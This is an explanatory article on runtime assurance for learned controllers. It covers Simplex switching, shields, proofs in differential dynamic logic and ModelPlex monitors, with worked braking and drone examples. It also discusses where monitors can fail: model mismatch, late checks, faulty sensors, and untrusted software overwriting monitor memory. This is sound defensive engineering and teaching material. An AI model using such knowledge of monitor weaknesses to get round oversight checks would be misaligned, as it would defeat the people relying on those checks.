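# Formal verification and path-based testing of runtime safety monitors for learned controllers

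## How a safety monitor surrounds a learned controller, and what can be proved about it

A learned controller is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers an aircraft and a language model that decides which software tools to call. Control engineers call such a program a policy because it maps observations, such as camera images or speeds, to commands. Nobody can review a large policy the way an inspector reviews ordinary code. Civil aviation expects a developer to show that software does what its requirements demand and nothing else, and Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a network's source code traces back to a requirement. Mathematical analysis of the network itself is computationally hard, and when Corsi, Amir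 and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of trained networks in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found none that was safe on its whole input domain.

Engineers therefore often leave the policy unverified and put a small deterministic program, the safety monitor, between it and the machine. The monitor checks the machine's state or the policy's command while the system runs, and overrides commands that would lead to danger. This technique, called runtime assurance, lets engineers verify a program short enough to analyse instead of the policy.

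Such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has protected the pilots of F-16 fighters since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the untrusted controller, and the monitor worked without any model of what he might do.

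### One control cycle

A monitored system has a policy, a monitor, a simpler and trusted fallback controller, and a plant, which is the physical system being controlled. They form a closed loop because each command changes the plant's state, and the new state affects the next command.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the example of a ground rover whose fallback controller simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Suppose that it drives straight at a wall, cannot reverse, brakes at 5 m/s² and runs ten control cycles a second. One cycle then goes like this:

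1. The sensors report a speed of 10 m/s and a distance to the wall of 11.5 m. In the vocabulary of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the standards body's document on runtime assurance, an "input manager" checks such readings for consistency before the monitor uses them.
2. The policy receives its observation and outputs a command: accelerate at 2 m/s².
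3. The monitor computes where this command would put the rover a tenth of a second later: 10.49 m from the wall, at 10.2 m/s. Stopping from there takes 10.40 m. The rover could still stop, so the switching condition, the test that decides whether the policy may act, comes out in the policy's favour.
4. The fallback controller has its own command ready, full braking, which goes unused this time.
5. A switch passes the policy's command to the actuators (here the motor and brakes), and the rover moves.

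In the next cycle the policy again commands 2 m/s². That would leave the rover 9.46 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 10.82 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the switch passes full braking instead. The rover ends the cycle 9.50 m from the wall and needs 9.41 m to stop. If it keeps braking, it stops about 9 cm from the wall.

The monitor tests the next state, and its test is stricter than checking whether the rover has hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet, although no command can prevent the crash. They call the set of states that satisfy the requirement the constraint set, and the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it the safe set. The monitor has to keep the plant inside the safe set.

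### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted advanced controller, a trusted simple one and a switch between them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s for purposes unrelated to machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to upgrade their software while running. Operators were keeping outdated programs because a faulty new one could halt the plant. The standard protection, having several computers vote on the output, made upgrades difficult because a new version on a minority of the computers would be outvoted, while a bug in a new version on the majority would bring down the system. Simplex let the new software take control only while the plant met its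 safety constraints. In a demonstration, the team balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited the audience to rewrite the control program as it ran, including by adding bugs. The paper reports that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" made the idea widely known. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the idea as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Boeing 777 already used a similar design, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope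 that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The pattern then carried over to learned controllers with little change. ASTM's standard, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation process, including machine learning. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in mission-critical engineering, uses a rules engine to switch between learned agents and validated solvers. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say the architecture is meant to separate capability from authority, so that the learned part supplies capability but has authority only under certain conditions.

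Designs differ in what happens after an intervention. In traditional Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback controller keeps control permanently. This is safe but usually ends the mission, so their version returns control to the network once a simulation of the network and plant predicts that no further intervention will be needed soon. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then releases control.

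They also differ in how much they override. Simplex replaces the whole controller for a while. A shield checks every action and replaces or forbids only the unsafe ones. For example, if the policy outputs a left turn when a robot has an obstacle on its left, the shield may make the robot turn right, and the policy selects the action again at the next step. Engineers can compute some shields in advance from a finite model of the plant. For continuous commands, a filter can compute the permitted command nearest to the policy's. In the rover's second cycle, such a filter would brake at about 4.6 m/s², where the switch brakes at 5 m/s². The gap is small because the rover is already almost out of room; in practice, engineers tune these filters to intervene earlier and more gently. Hard switching can flip back and forth between controllers, wearing out actuators and alarming passengers. A filter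 is smoother, but it must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which adds computation that must fit on small hardware and code that must be verified.

### Why the policy can be anything

Sha explains the logic with a program that has two sorting routines, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast routine can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, the program checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast routine exceeds its time limit, the program uses the slow routine instead. The combined system therefore always sorts correctly, whatever the fast routine does, and Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human did the sorting.

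The same reasoning works for the rover, with one extra step. Call a state safe if the rover can still stop, that is, if $v^2 \le 2ad$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. Suppose the rover is safe at the start of a cycle of length $T$. If the monitor accepts the policy's command, the next state is safe, because that is exactly what the monitor has just computed. If it rejects the command, the rover brakes, and its new speed and distance are

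$$v' = v - aT, \qquad d' = d - vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 .$$

Substituting these gives $v'^2 - 2ad' = v^2 - 2ad$. Braking leaves the margin unchanged, so the next state is also safe. (If the rover stops partway through the cycle, it stays stopped.) There are no other cases, so every step preserves safety. Since the rover also starts in a safe state, every state it reaches is safe. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant.

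The proof does not depend on the policy. It allows the policy's command to be any value of its data type, which is the arbitrary-output assumption. Engineers can therefore retrain, enlarge or replace the network without redoing the proof. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one of the main advantages of runtime assurance over verifying the controller is that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Phan and colleagues make the fullest use of this independence, retraining their network during operation while the fallback controller is in control. ASTM wrote its 2021 revision partly so that a developer could upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval.

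A proof that allows an "arbitrary" controller can still depend on other assumptions, though. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues treat the advanced controller in their drone examples as a black box but still assume limits on the drone's speed. Something trustworthy has to enforce such a limit, whether the physics of the motors or code that clips the command. Faulty software can also do harm without issuing a bad command, by overwriting the monitor's memory or using so much processor time that the monitor runs late. Sha therefore requires protection and timeliness as well as a correct fallback. The 1995 design offered separate address spaces for protection and a higher scheduling priority for the safety unit to keep it on time. A proof about commands alone assumes both protection and timeliness.

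The proof also does not guarantee useful behaviour, since a monitor that brakes in every cycle satisfies it. For this reason, the Auto GCAS developers ranked their requirements with do no harm first, do not interfere second, and prevent collisions third. A 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, to learn when an intervention stops being a nuisance. It led to a rule that the system should act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A good monitor therefore does not make up for a bad policy. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, holds that the system a monitor watches must still be assured.

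### Four questions that need different evidence

"The monitor keeps the rover safe" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them says little about the rest:

- The switching rule is safe for the modelled plant.
- The code implements that rule.
- The monitor and the fallback controller work in the real closed loop.
- The monitor's inputs are true.

Brat and Pai make much the same distinctions, asking for separate assurance that the monitor's specification is correct, that the executable program implements it, that the fallback is safe from any viable state, and that the inputs are valid.

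The algebra above settles whether the rule is safe for a rover that obeys those two equations. Larger plants need longer proofs, often with a computer checking each step, but these provide the same kind of evidence.

It does not show that the code is correct. A programmer who stores the distance in whole metres, rounded up, turns 10.49 m into 11 m and overstates the distance by about half a metre. An analyst can find such errors by studying the program's paths. A path is one sequence of branch decisions from the program's entry to its exit, so ten independent if-statements in a row produce 1,024 paths. For each path, the analyst can write the program's behaviour as a formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that takes a formula over numbers, bits or arrays and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. On hard formulas, the solver may run out of time and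 do neither. For the rover, the formula would be true when the code accepts the command and the rover can no longer stop. A solution gives the speed, distance and command that trigger a bug. If no path has a solution, the code is correct for every input within the formula's assumptions.

Correct code can still fail to prevent a crash if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. If they deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, the rover in the example hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A delay of 0.05 s before the brakes engage would also use up more than the spare 9 cm. Designers therefore add buffers or prove the rule for a range of braking strengths. Whether that range is wide enough depends on the rover, so somebody has to measure its braking and run the whole control loop.

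The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the range finder reads half a metre too long, the rover hits the wall at about 2 m/s even if the rule is proved, the code is correct and the brakes work. Cofer describes one response for an aircraft that taxis by camera, using a network to estimate its distance from the centre line. The monitors estimate the same distance without the network, using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and can command the aircraft to slow down or halt. When a network deliberately trained only on morning images ran in the afternoon, the monitors intervened. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They clearly can for a rover and a wall, but I would not assume so where safety depends on recognising what is in an image, because the monitor may then need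 a learned component of its own.

### Proof and testing

A proof covers every case of a model, whereas a test runs the real program on only one chosen case. Testing can therefore miss failures, as Corsi and colleagues show. The five best of their trained agents on a simple navigation task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification tool then found inputs for each agent that would lead to a collision.

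Unlike tests, a proof covers every case, including ones no tester would think of, but it applies only to a model of the system. Writing the model can be useful in itself. When Slagel and colleagues set out to prove that one drone could follow another safely, they could not complete the proof until they added an upper limit on the time between the monitor's checks, which gave them a requirement for the sensors. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers find such departures by testing the real system. Zheng and colleagues want the final safety argument to keep evidence from proofs separate from evidence from tests, so that a threshold tuned by experiment is not mistaken for a proved one.

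The combination also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a rover with a proved switching rule hits the wall in a test, and the proof is sound, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false on that run. The engineers can then check the code, the brakes and the range finder.

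## Proving that the switching rule is safe for any controller

The rover's monitor computes where the policy's command would lead. A simpler monitor uses only the vehicle's state to decide whether the policy may act until the next check. Its switching condition must therefore include enough margin for the worst command the policy could give, and a single proof has to cover every possible command.

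### A vehicle and a fixed obstacle

A vehicle drives at speed $v$ towards an obstacle a distance $g$ away. It must stop at least $D = 10$ m short of the obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at $B = 5$ m/s². Its motor cannot accelerate it by more than $A = 2$ m/s², whatever the policy outputs. The monitor checks the state every $T = 0.5$ s.

By the rover's formula for stopping distance, the vehicle can still stop in time as long as it meets the stopping condition

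$$g \ge D + \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

The monitor lets the policy act only under a stricter switching condition:

$$g \ge D + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

The terms $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2$ give the distance the vehicle covers if the policy applies maximum acceleration until the next check. The last term is the stopping distance from the speed the vehicle has reached by that check.

The claim is that the stopping condition is an invariant. Suppose it holds at the start of a cycle.

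- **The policy acts.** The switching condition holds, or the monitor would not have allowed this. At any moment in the cycle the vehicle has covered at most $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2$ and its speed is at most $v + AT$. The remaining gap is therefore at least $D + (v+AT)^2/(2B)$, which is enough to stop from $v + AT$ and so from any lower speed.
- **The fallback controller brakes.** As with the rover, braking leaves the margin $g - v^2/(2B)$ unchanged, because the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance. Stronger brakes would increase the margin.

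Either way, the stopping condition holds throughout the cycle. If it holds when the vehicle sets off, it always holds, and it implies $g \ge D$. The policy can change its command mid-cycle, since the argument uses only the motor's limit. The checks can also come early, because the argument uses $T$ only as an upper bound.

At 20 m/s the stopping condition requires 50 m and the switching condition 64.35 m. The monitor must use the larger threshold because 50 m is enough to stop 10 m short only if braking starts immediately. Suppose the vehicle is exactly 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the monitor lets the policy act. If the policy accelerates, half a second later the vehicle is 39.75 m away at 21 m/s. The monitor then applies full braking, but stopping takes 44.1 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. If the same acceleration starts at 64.35 m instead, it leaves 54.1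 m, and the vehicle stops exactly 10 m short.

The 50 m monitor fails because it intervenes only after the invariant has broken. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) warn in *ModelPlex* that a controller proved safe inside an invariant has no guarantee outside it. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the invariant still holds.

The difference between the two thresholds simplifies to

$$\left(1 + \frac{A}{B}\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2\right),$$

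which is 14.35 m here. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, arrive at the same correction for a car on a highway. It is the price of checking only now and then. At 20 m/s, a monitor that runs every 0.1 s could use a threshold of 52.8 m, while one that runs every second would need 79.4 m.

A monitor that reads the command can use the commanded acceleration in place of $A$. A command to hold 20 m/s then requires a gap of 60 m, while a command for full braking requires only 50 m. Commands that would stop the vehicle before the next check need an extra case in the formula, which Prebet and colleagues treat separately.

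### The same proof in a theorem prover

With steering, other traffic or brakes of varying strength, the algebra soon splits into more cases than a person can reliably check by hand. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes it as a logic for hybrid programs, which mix the discrete decisions of software with the continuous motion of a machine. The braking vehicle has a control part and a plant part:

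$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ctrl} &\equiv (?M;\ a := *;\ ?(-B \le a \le A))\ \cup\ (?v > 0;\ a := -B)\ \cup\ (?v = 0;\ a := 0)\\
\text{plant} &\equiv t := 0;\ \{g' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \ \&\ \ v \ge 0 \wedge t \le T\}
\end{aligned}$$

$M$ is the switching condition. A test such as $?M$ discards the run if $M$ is false, and $a := *$ gives $a$ an arbitrary value. The semicolon means "and then", and $\cup$ means "or". The vehicle follows the differential equations in braces for any length of time, but only while the condition after & holds. So the policy may choose any acceleration within the physical limits if $M$ is true, and the vehicle may always brake.

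The logic writes $[\alpha]P$ for "$P$ is true after every run of $\alpha$" and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ for "$P$ is true after at least one run". A star means any number of repetitions. The safety claim becomes

$$v \ge 0 \,\wedge\, g \ge D + \frac{v^2}{2B}\ \rightarrow\ [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ g \ge D.$$

Since the motion may end at any moment, "after every run" includes the moments between checks.

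The proof breaks down the claim one operator at a time. The rule for loops requires an invariant that holds at the start, is preserved by each cycle and implies $g \ge D$. The stopping condition meets all three requirements. The rule for $\cup$ splits the cycle into a policy case and a braking case, as in the proof by hand. The rule for $a := *$ turns the arbitrary choice into "for every $a$", which formalizes the arbitrary-output assumption. For the motion, the prover can substitute the solution of the differential equations or, where they have no convenient solution, reason about rates of change, as in the braking case with $g - v^2/(2B)$.

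The remaining formulas are arithmetic on real numbers. An algorithm can always decide them in principle, but the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, relies on a core of under 2,000 lines for the soundness of its proofs. It passes the arithmetic to Mathematica or the SMT solver Z3, which must also be correct, except on problems of moderate size where the prover can check a certificate for the answer.

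A formula about every run covers only the runs in the model, so leaving some out by mistake can make it easier to prove. The branch for $v = 0$ prevents one such mistake. Without it, time could not advance in the model after a braking vehicle had stopped, because further braking would make $v$ negative. The proof would still succeed, but it would not cover what happens after the stop. Prebet and colleagues avoid this problem by resetting the acceleration to zero when a car comes to rest.

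Their highway proof extends the method to a case where the obstacle is another car, which may accelerate or brake freely. The controlled car's braking strength can vary between two bounds, and its reaction time can vary up to $T$. When the controlled car is behind, the worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, so the condition compares where the two cars would stop. KeYmaera X checked the proof with every constant left as a symbol, and the guarantee holds for a trip of any length.

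### NASA's rule for any Simplex system

Researchers at NASA proved the general pattern, so that an engineer does not have to start from the beginning for each vehicle. Slagel, Moscato and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, built the logic into PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover. The resulting tool, Plaidypvs, can reason about a hybrid program even when one of its components has no definition, which suits a neural network. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, then used it to describe every Simplex system by one program:

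$$\big((?M;\ m_{\tau,M}(\alpha))\ \cup\ (?\neg M;\ \beta)\big)^*$$

Here $\alpha$ is the plant under the policy, $\beta$ is the plant under the fallback controller, and $\tau$ is the longest time between checks. In $m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)$, $\alpha$ runs in stretches of at most $\tau$, each starting with a check that $M$ is true.

To prove that a safety property $S$ always holds, the engineer chooses a handover condition $G$ and proves three subgoals:

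1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. From a safe state, the monitored policy always ends in a state where $S$ holds and where $M$ or $G$ holds. So whenever a check fails, $G$ is true.
3. From any state where $G$ holds, the fallback controller maintains $S$ however often it runs.

For the braking vehicle, $S$ is $g \ge D$, $M$ is the switching condition and $G$ is the stopping condition. The proof by hand then establishes the required facts about the policy and the brakes. The rule does not provide a way to find $G$, and I expect finding it to be the hard part for a more complex plant.

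The NASA team's first example is also a vehicle that brakes before a wall. It starts from rest, and $A$ is both its maximum acceleration and its braking rate. As in their drone proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they had to limit the time between checks, here to $\tau \le \sqrt{(W-D)/A}$, where $W - D$ is the room between the starting point and the place where the vehicle must stop. The switching condition above explains this limit. With $v = 0$, it lets a vehicle set off only if $g - D \ge (1 + A/B)\tfrac{1}{2}AT^2$, and when $A$ and $B$ are equal, the right-hand side is $AT^2$. With 20 m of room and 5 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, the monitor has to check at least every two seconds. If it checks less often, the policy could use up the braking room before the next check.

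In this version, the fallback controller may keep control indefinitely. A second version, which Slagel and colleagues use for drones, monitors the fallback controller too. The fallback controller stays in charge while a condition $N$ holds, and the engineer must prove an extra subgoal, that $M$ is true whenever $N$ is false. The policy can regain control quickly. In the braking example, a vehicle 64 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s just fails the switching condition. After one cycle of braking, it is 54.6 m away at 17.5 m/s, where the threshold is 53.2 m, so the policy could take over again. An engineer who wants fewer switches can choose an $N$ that keeps the brakes on until there is more room. A further rule establishes that some run of the fallback controller restores $M$, but not that every run does.

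The team applied these rules to three drone problems, each with an unspecified policy.

In the first, one drone follows another, and both keep their speeds between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$. If the follower gets too close, it brakes to $V_{\min}$. Seen from a frame that moves at $V_{\min}$, this is the obstacle problem again. In the worst case the follower closes at $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ for a whole sampling period and then brakes, so a gap of

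$$D + (V_{\max} - V_{\min})\tau + \frac{(V_{\max} - V_{\min})^2}{2A}$$

is sufficient. The paper prints a smaller threshold, which appears to omit the distance covered during the sampling delay, so anyone who reuses the example should check it against the published PVS files. The limit on sampling that the team reports for this example is $\tau \le (V_{\max} - V_{\min})/A$, the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. The threshold derived here does not need that limit, since a longer delay simply increases the gap. The limit may therefore come from the way the team wrote its condition.

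The second problem is a head-on encounter, for example between delivery drones in a street lined with tall buildings. The fallback controller keeps flying forwards but moves sideways until the drones are at least $D$ apart laterally. With no initial sideways speed, this takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds, during which the drones may approach each other at up to $2V_{\max}$. The manoeuvre must therefore begin at a distance of $D + 2V_{\max}(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A})$. For $D = 50$ m, $A = 4$ m/s², $V_{\max} = 10$ m/s and $\tau = 1$ s between checks, this distance is 170 m. The policy takes over again once the intruder is more than $D$ behind.

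In the third proof, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The policy may fly in an inner circle. In the ring around it, the fallback controller turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies straight there. The ring must be wide enough for the distance the aircraft flies before the monitor detects that it has left the inner circle, plus the diameter of its widest turn. The inner circle must be large enough to keep the centre outside the aircraft's turning circle, because otherwise the aircraft would circle forever without facing the centre. All three proofs produce design requirements as well as a guarantee.

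### Deriving the monitor from the proved model

The proof covers $\text{ctrl}$, a mathematical description that does not fix the acceleration, but the vehicle runs a neural network and compiled code. To connect the two, ModelPlex derives a formula from the proved model for checking whether the model allows an observed step.

Write $a^+$, $g^+$ and $v^+$ for the values after the controller has run. The question is whether some run of $\text{ctrl}$ leads from the old values to the new ones, or in symbols whether

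$$\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,(a = a^+ \wedge g = g^+ \wedge v = v^+).$$

No program could conveniently evaluate this in every cycle, so ModelPlex uses the logic's proof rules to simplify it. A choice becomes "or", and a test becomes a condition. The arbitrary assignment becomes "there is a value of $a$", and since that value has to equal $a^+$, the prover can put $a^+$ in its place. For the braking vehicle the result is

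$$\big((M \wedge -B \le a^+ \le A)\ \vee\ (v > 0 \wedge a^+ = -B)\ \vee\ (v = 0 \wedge a^+ = 0)\big)\ \wedge\ g^+ = g\ \wedge\ v^+ = v.$$

Mitsch and Platzer call such a formula a controller monitor. The safety proof covers any step for which the formula is true. Otherwise, the fallback controller's command replaces the policy's. The last two equations are needed to catch a controller that overwrites a measurement it should only read.

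This formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand, as Mitsch and Platzer show with a water tank example. Their model resets a clock to zero and then lets it run. Someone who copies conditions straight from the program may require the clock to be zero at the end of the cycle, when it should be allowed any value up to the sampling period. ModelPlex derives the formula by proof steps, so the formula comes with a proof that it is correct.

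Almost all the work happens before deployment, when someone builds the model and proves it safe, and the prover eliminates the quantifiers. During operation, the monitor only inserts measured numbers into an arithmetic formula. The formula assumes exact real numbers, which a processor does not have; a tool called VeriPhy translates it into machine code. The basic method also assumes sensors measure every variable the formula needs.

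The formula can also be used to select an action from the network's options instead of triggering the fallback controller. A network that chooses among several actions usually ranks them, and Prebet and colleagues describe a method that takes the highest-ranked action that passes the test. This follows the network's ranking as closely as safety permits.

### Checking an unproved fallback at run time

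The safety arguments so far require a proof that the fallback controller is safe. This proof takes one derivative for a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, but there may be no known proof for several fighter jets that turn to avoid each other. One line of work looks for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that marks a boundary the plant cannot cross under the fallback controller. In the braking example, $g - D - v^2/(2B)$ is the barrier certificate. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses such certificates to prove the fallback controller safe.

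Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the advance proof. Their monitor trusts neither controller and always keeps a plan that it has already checked. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the policy's.
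3. The monitor works out on a model of the plant what the plan would do. If the plant would stay safe during the plan and for ever after, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the list. If only one command is left, the plant repeats it.

For the braking vehicle, a plan might be "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a halt". At 20 m/s, this plan passes the monitor's check if the vehicle is 65 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it fails, and the vehicle follows the plan stored in the previous cycle. The monitor gives the same results as the 64.35 m threshold, but by simulation.

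The safety theorem has a short proof. The monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, and carrying out the first command of a safe plan leaves a plan that is safe from the next state, so a system that starts with a safe plan always has one. This remains true if the fallback controller is wrong, or if the check takes too long and the monitor abandons it. A second theorem concerns usefulness. The policy always keeps control if it never gives a command from which recovery is impossible, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

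An engineer still has to do some reasoning in advance. Because every simulation has to end, the engineer must specify final states from which nothing can go wrong. For the braking vehicle, this state is standing still. For robots moving on a flat surface, Mehmood and colleagues require that the straight lines along which the robots are heading do not cross. For aircraft, they require that the wings are nearly level and that the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. The aircraft argument is less rigorous because it assumes that the aircraft keep flying straight and level.

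The fallback controller for simulated F-16s was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance table designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With run-time checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The checks also made the system less intrusive. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them fly closer to their intended routes and still kept them 1,600 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, and the checked system kept them 1,500.5 feet apart.

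The monitor's checks take time in every cycle. For seven robots with uncertain positions or disturbed motion, the monitor has to compute all the states they might reach, which took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, simulating a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. A late check is safe because the stored plan remains available, but if every check were late, the policy would never control the aircraft. Faster code or several processors would reduce the delay.

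### When the plant departs from the model

All the methods above, like the rover's proof, are open to the objection that they rely on a model of the plant. If worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, a vehicle that accelerates from the 64.35 m threshold reaches 21 m/s with 54.1 m left but needs 55.1 m to stop.

Platzer illustrates the objection with a proved model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" leaves the proof valid but makes no car safer. The proof does not fit a real ball either, because the model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. Mehmood and colleagues accept the need for an accurate model because conventional control theory needs one too. That is fair, but a symbolic proof like the highway one holds for every braking strength in a range, whereas a single simulation tests one value. To cover a range, the run-time check has to compute sets of reachable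 states, as the robot monitor did. The F-16 check ran ordinary simulations, and with fifteen aircraft the result was half a foot above the limit.

A proof's model and the system it describes can also differ in what an action does. Prebet and colleagues proved their car safe according to a written specification in which the "brake" action slows the car down. In the simulator that came with the specification, the default version of that action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. The proof did not apply to that simulator, and they had to change the simulator's settings and train a new network.

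ModelPlex addresses the problem by checking the plant as well as the controller. Its model monitor compares each new measurement with what the equations allow, given some tolerance for noise. With the worn brakes, the model predicts that half a second of full braking takes the vehicle from 21 to 18.5 m/s, but the sensors show 19. The monitor detects the discrepancy, but the vehicle has no stronger brakes to fall back on. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each command whether the next state could become unsafe if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. In the braking example, allowing for brakes as weak as 4 m/s² raises the switching threshold at 20 m/s from 64.35 m to about 75.4 m. Someone still has to state how weak the brakes can get, because, as Mitsch and Platzer point out, no guarantee is possible without a limit on the deviation.

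A strict monitor can raise unnecessary alarms when the proved model is simple. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) put a ModelPlex controller monitor around a neural network that drove a simulated race car. On an L-shaped track, the car stayed near the centre line, but the monitor raised alarms at many points. The proved model did not include wheel slip or counter-steering, so the monitor flagged some normal driving as a violation. A more detailed model would remove some of these alarms but would take more work to prove.

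Lin and colleagues instead let the car violate the proved condition as long as a second monitor, which computed the car's reachable positions over a short horizon from a different model of its motion, found no collision. On two other tracks, where the network alone drove off the road, the combined system kept the car on it. Allowing violations avoids needless interventions but gives up part of the proof. While the car violates the condition, safety is guaranteed only until the end of the second monitor's horizon, and the fallback controller that has to bring the car back solves an optimisation problem that has not been proved to always have a solution.

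## Computing a shield from a finite model

For the proofs in the previous section, an engineer has to find the invariant before a prover can check it. If the plant model has finitely many states, a program can find both the invariant and every action that preserves it. The resulting table of permitted actions is a shield.

The program treats control as a game. In each turn the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any next state the model allows. The environment is everything the controller does not decide, such as wind or other vehicles. The controller loses if the plant ever enters an unsafe state. The game treats the wind as an opponent because a strategy that wins against the worst possible wind also wins against every other wind.

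Let $W_0$ be the set of states that are not yet unsafe, and write $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ if action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$. The program repeatedly deletes every state in which no action is sure to stay inside the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k \;:\; \exists a\ \forall s'\ (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W_k) \,\}.$$

The sets can only shrink, so with finitely many states the deletions must stop. The final set $W$, the winning region, is a fixed point of the formula: another round would leave it unchanged. It is also the largest such set, because a set in which every state has an action that is sure to stay inside never loses a state. The shield then permits in each state

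$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\, a \;:\; \forall s'\ (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W) \,\}.$$

A program can get the same result by working backwards from the unsafe states. According to the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph.

### A vehicle on a line of cells

Suppose a vehicle is $d$ cells from a wall and has a speed $v$ of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step it changes its speed by at most one and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if $d$ falls below 0. The table gives the smallest distance that survives each round of deletion.

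| | $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the first round, the program deletes the state $d=0$, $v=2$, because even a braking vehicle would move one cell into the wall. It also deletes $v=3$ at distances 0 and 1. The state $d=2$, $v=3$ remains after this round because braking leads to $d=0$, $v=2$, which is not a crash. Since $d=0$, $v=2$ has been deleted, the program deletes $d=2$, $v=3$ in the second round. The third round deletes no states. A vehicle at speed 2 therefore needs $d \ge 1$, and one at speed 3 needs $d \ge 3$.

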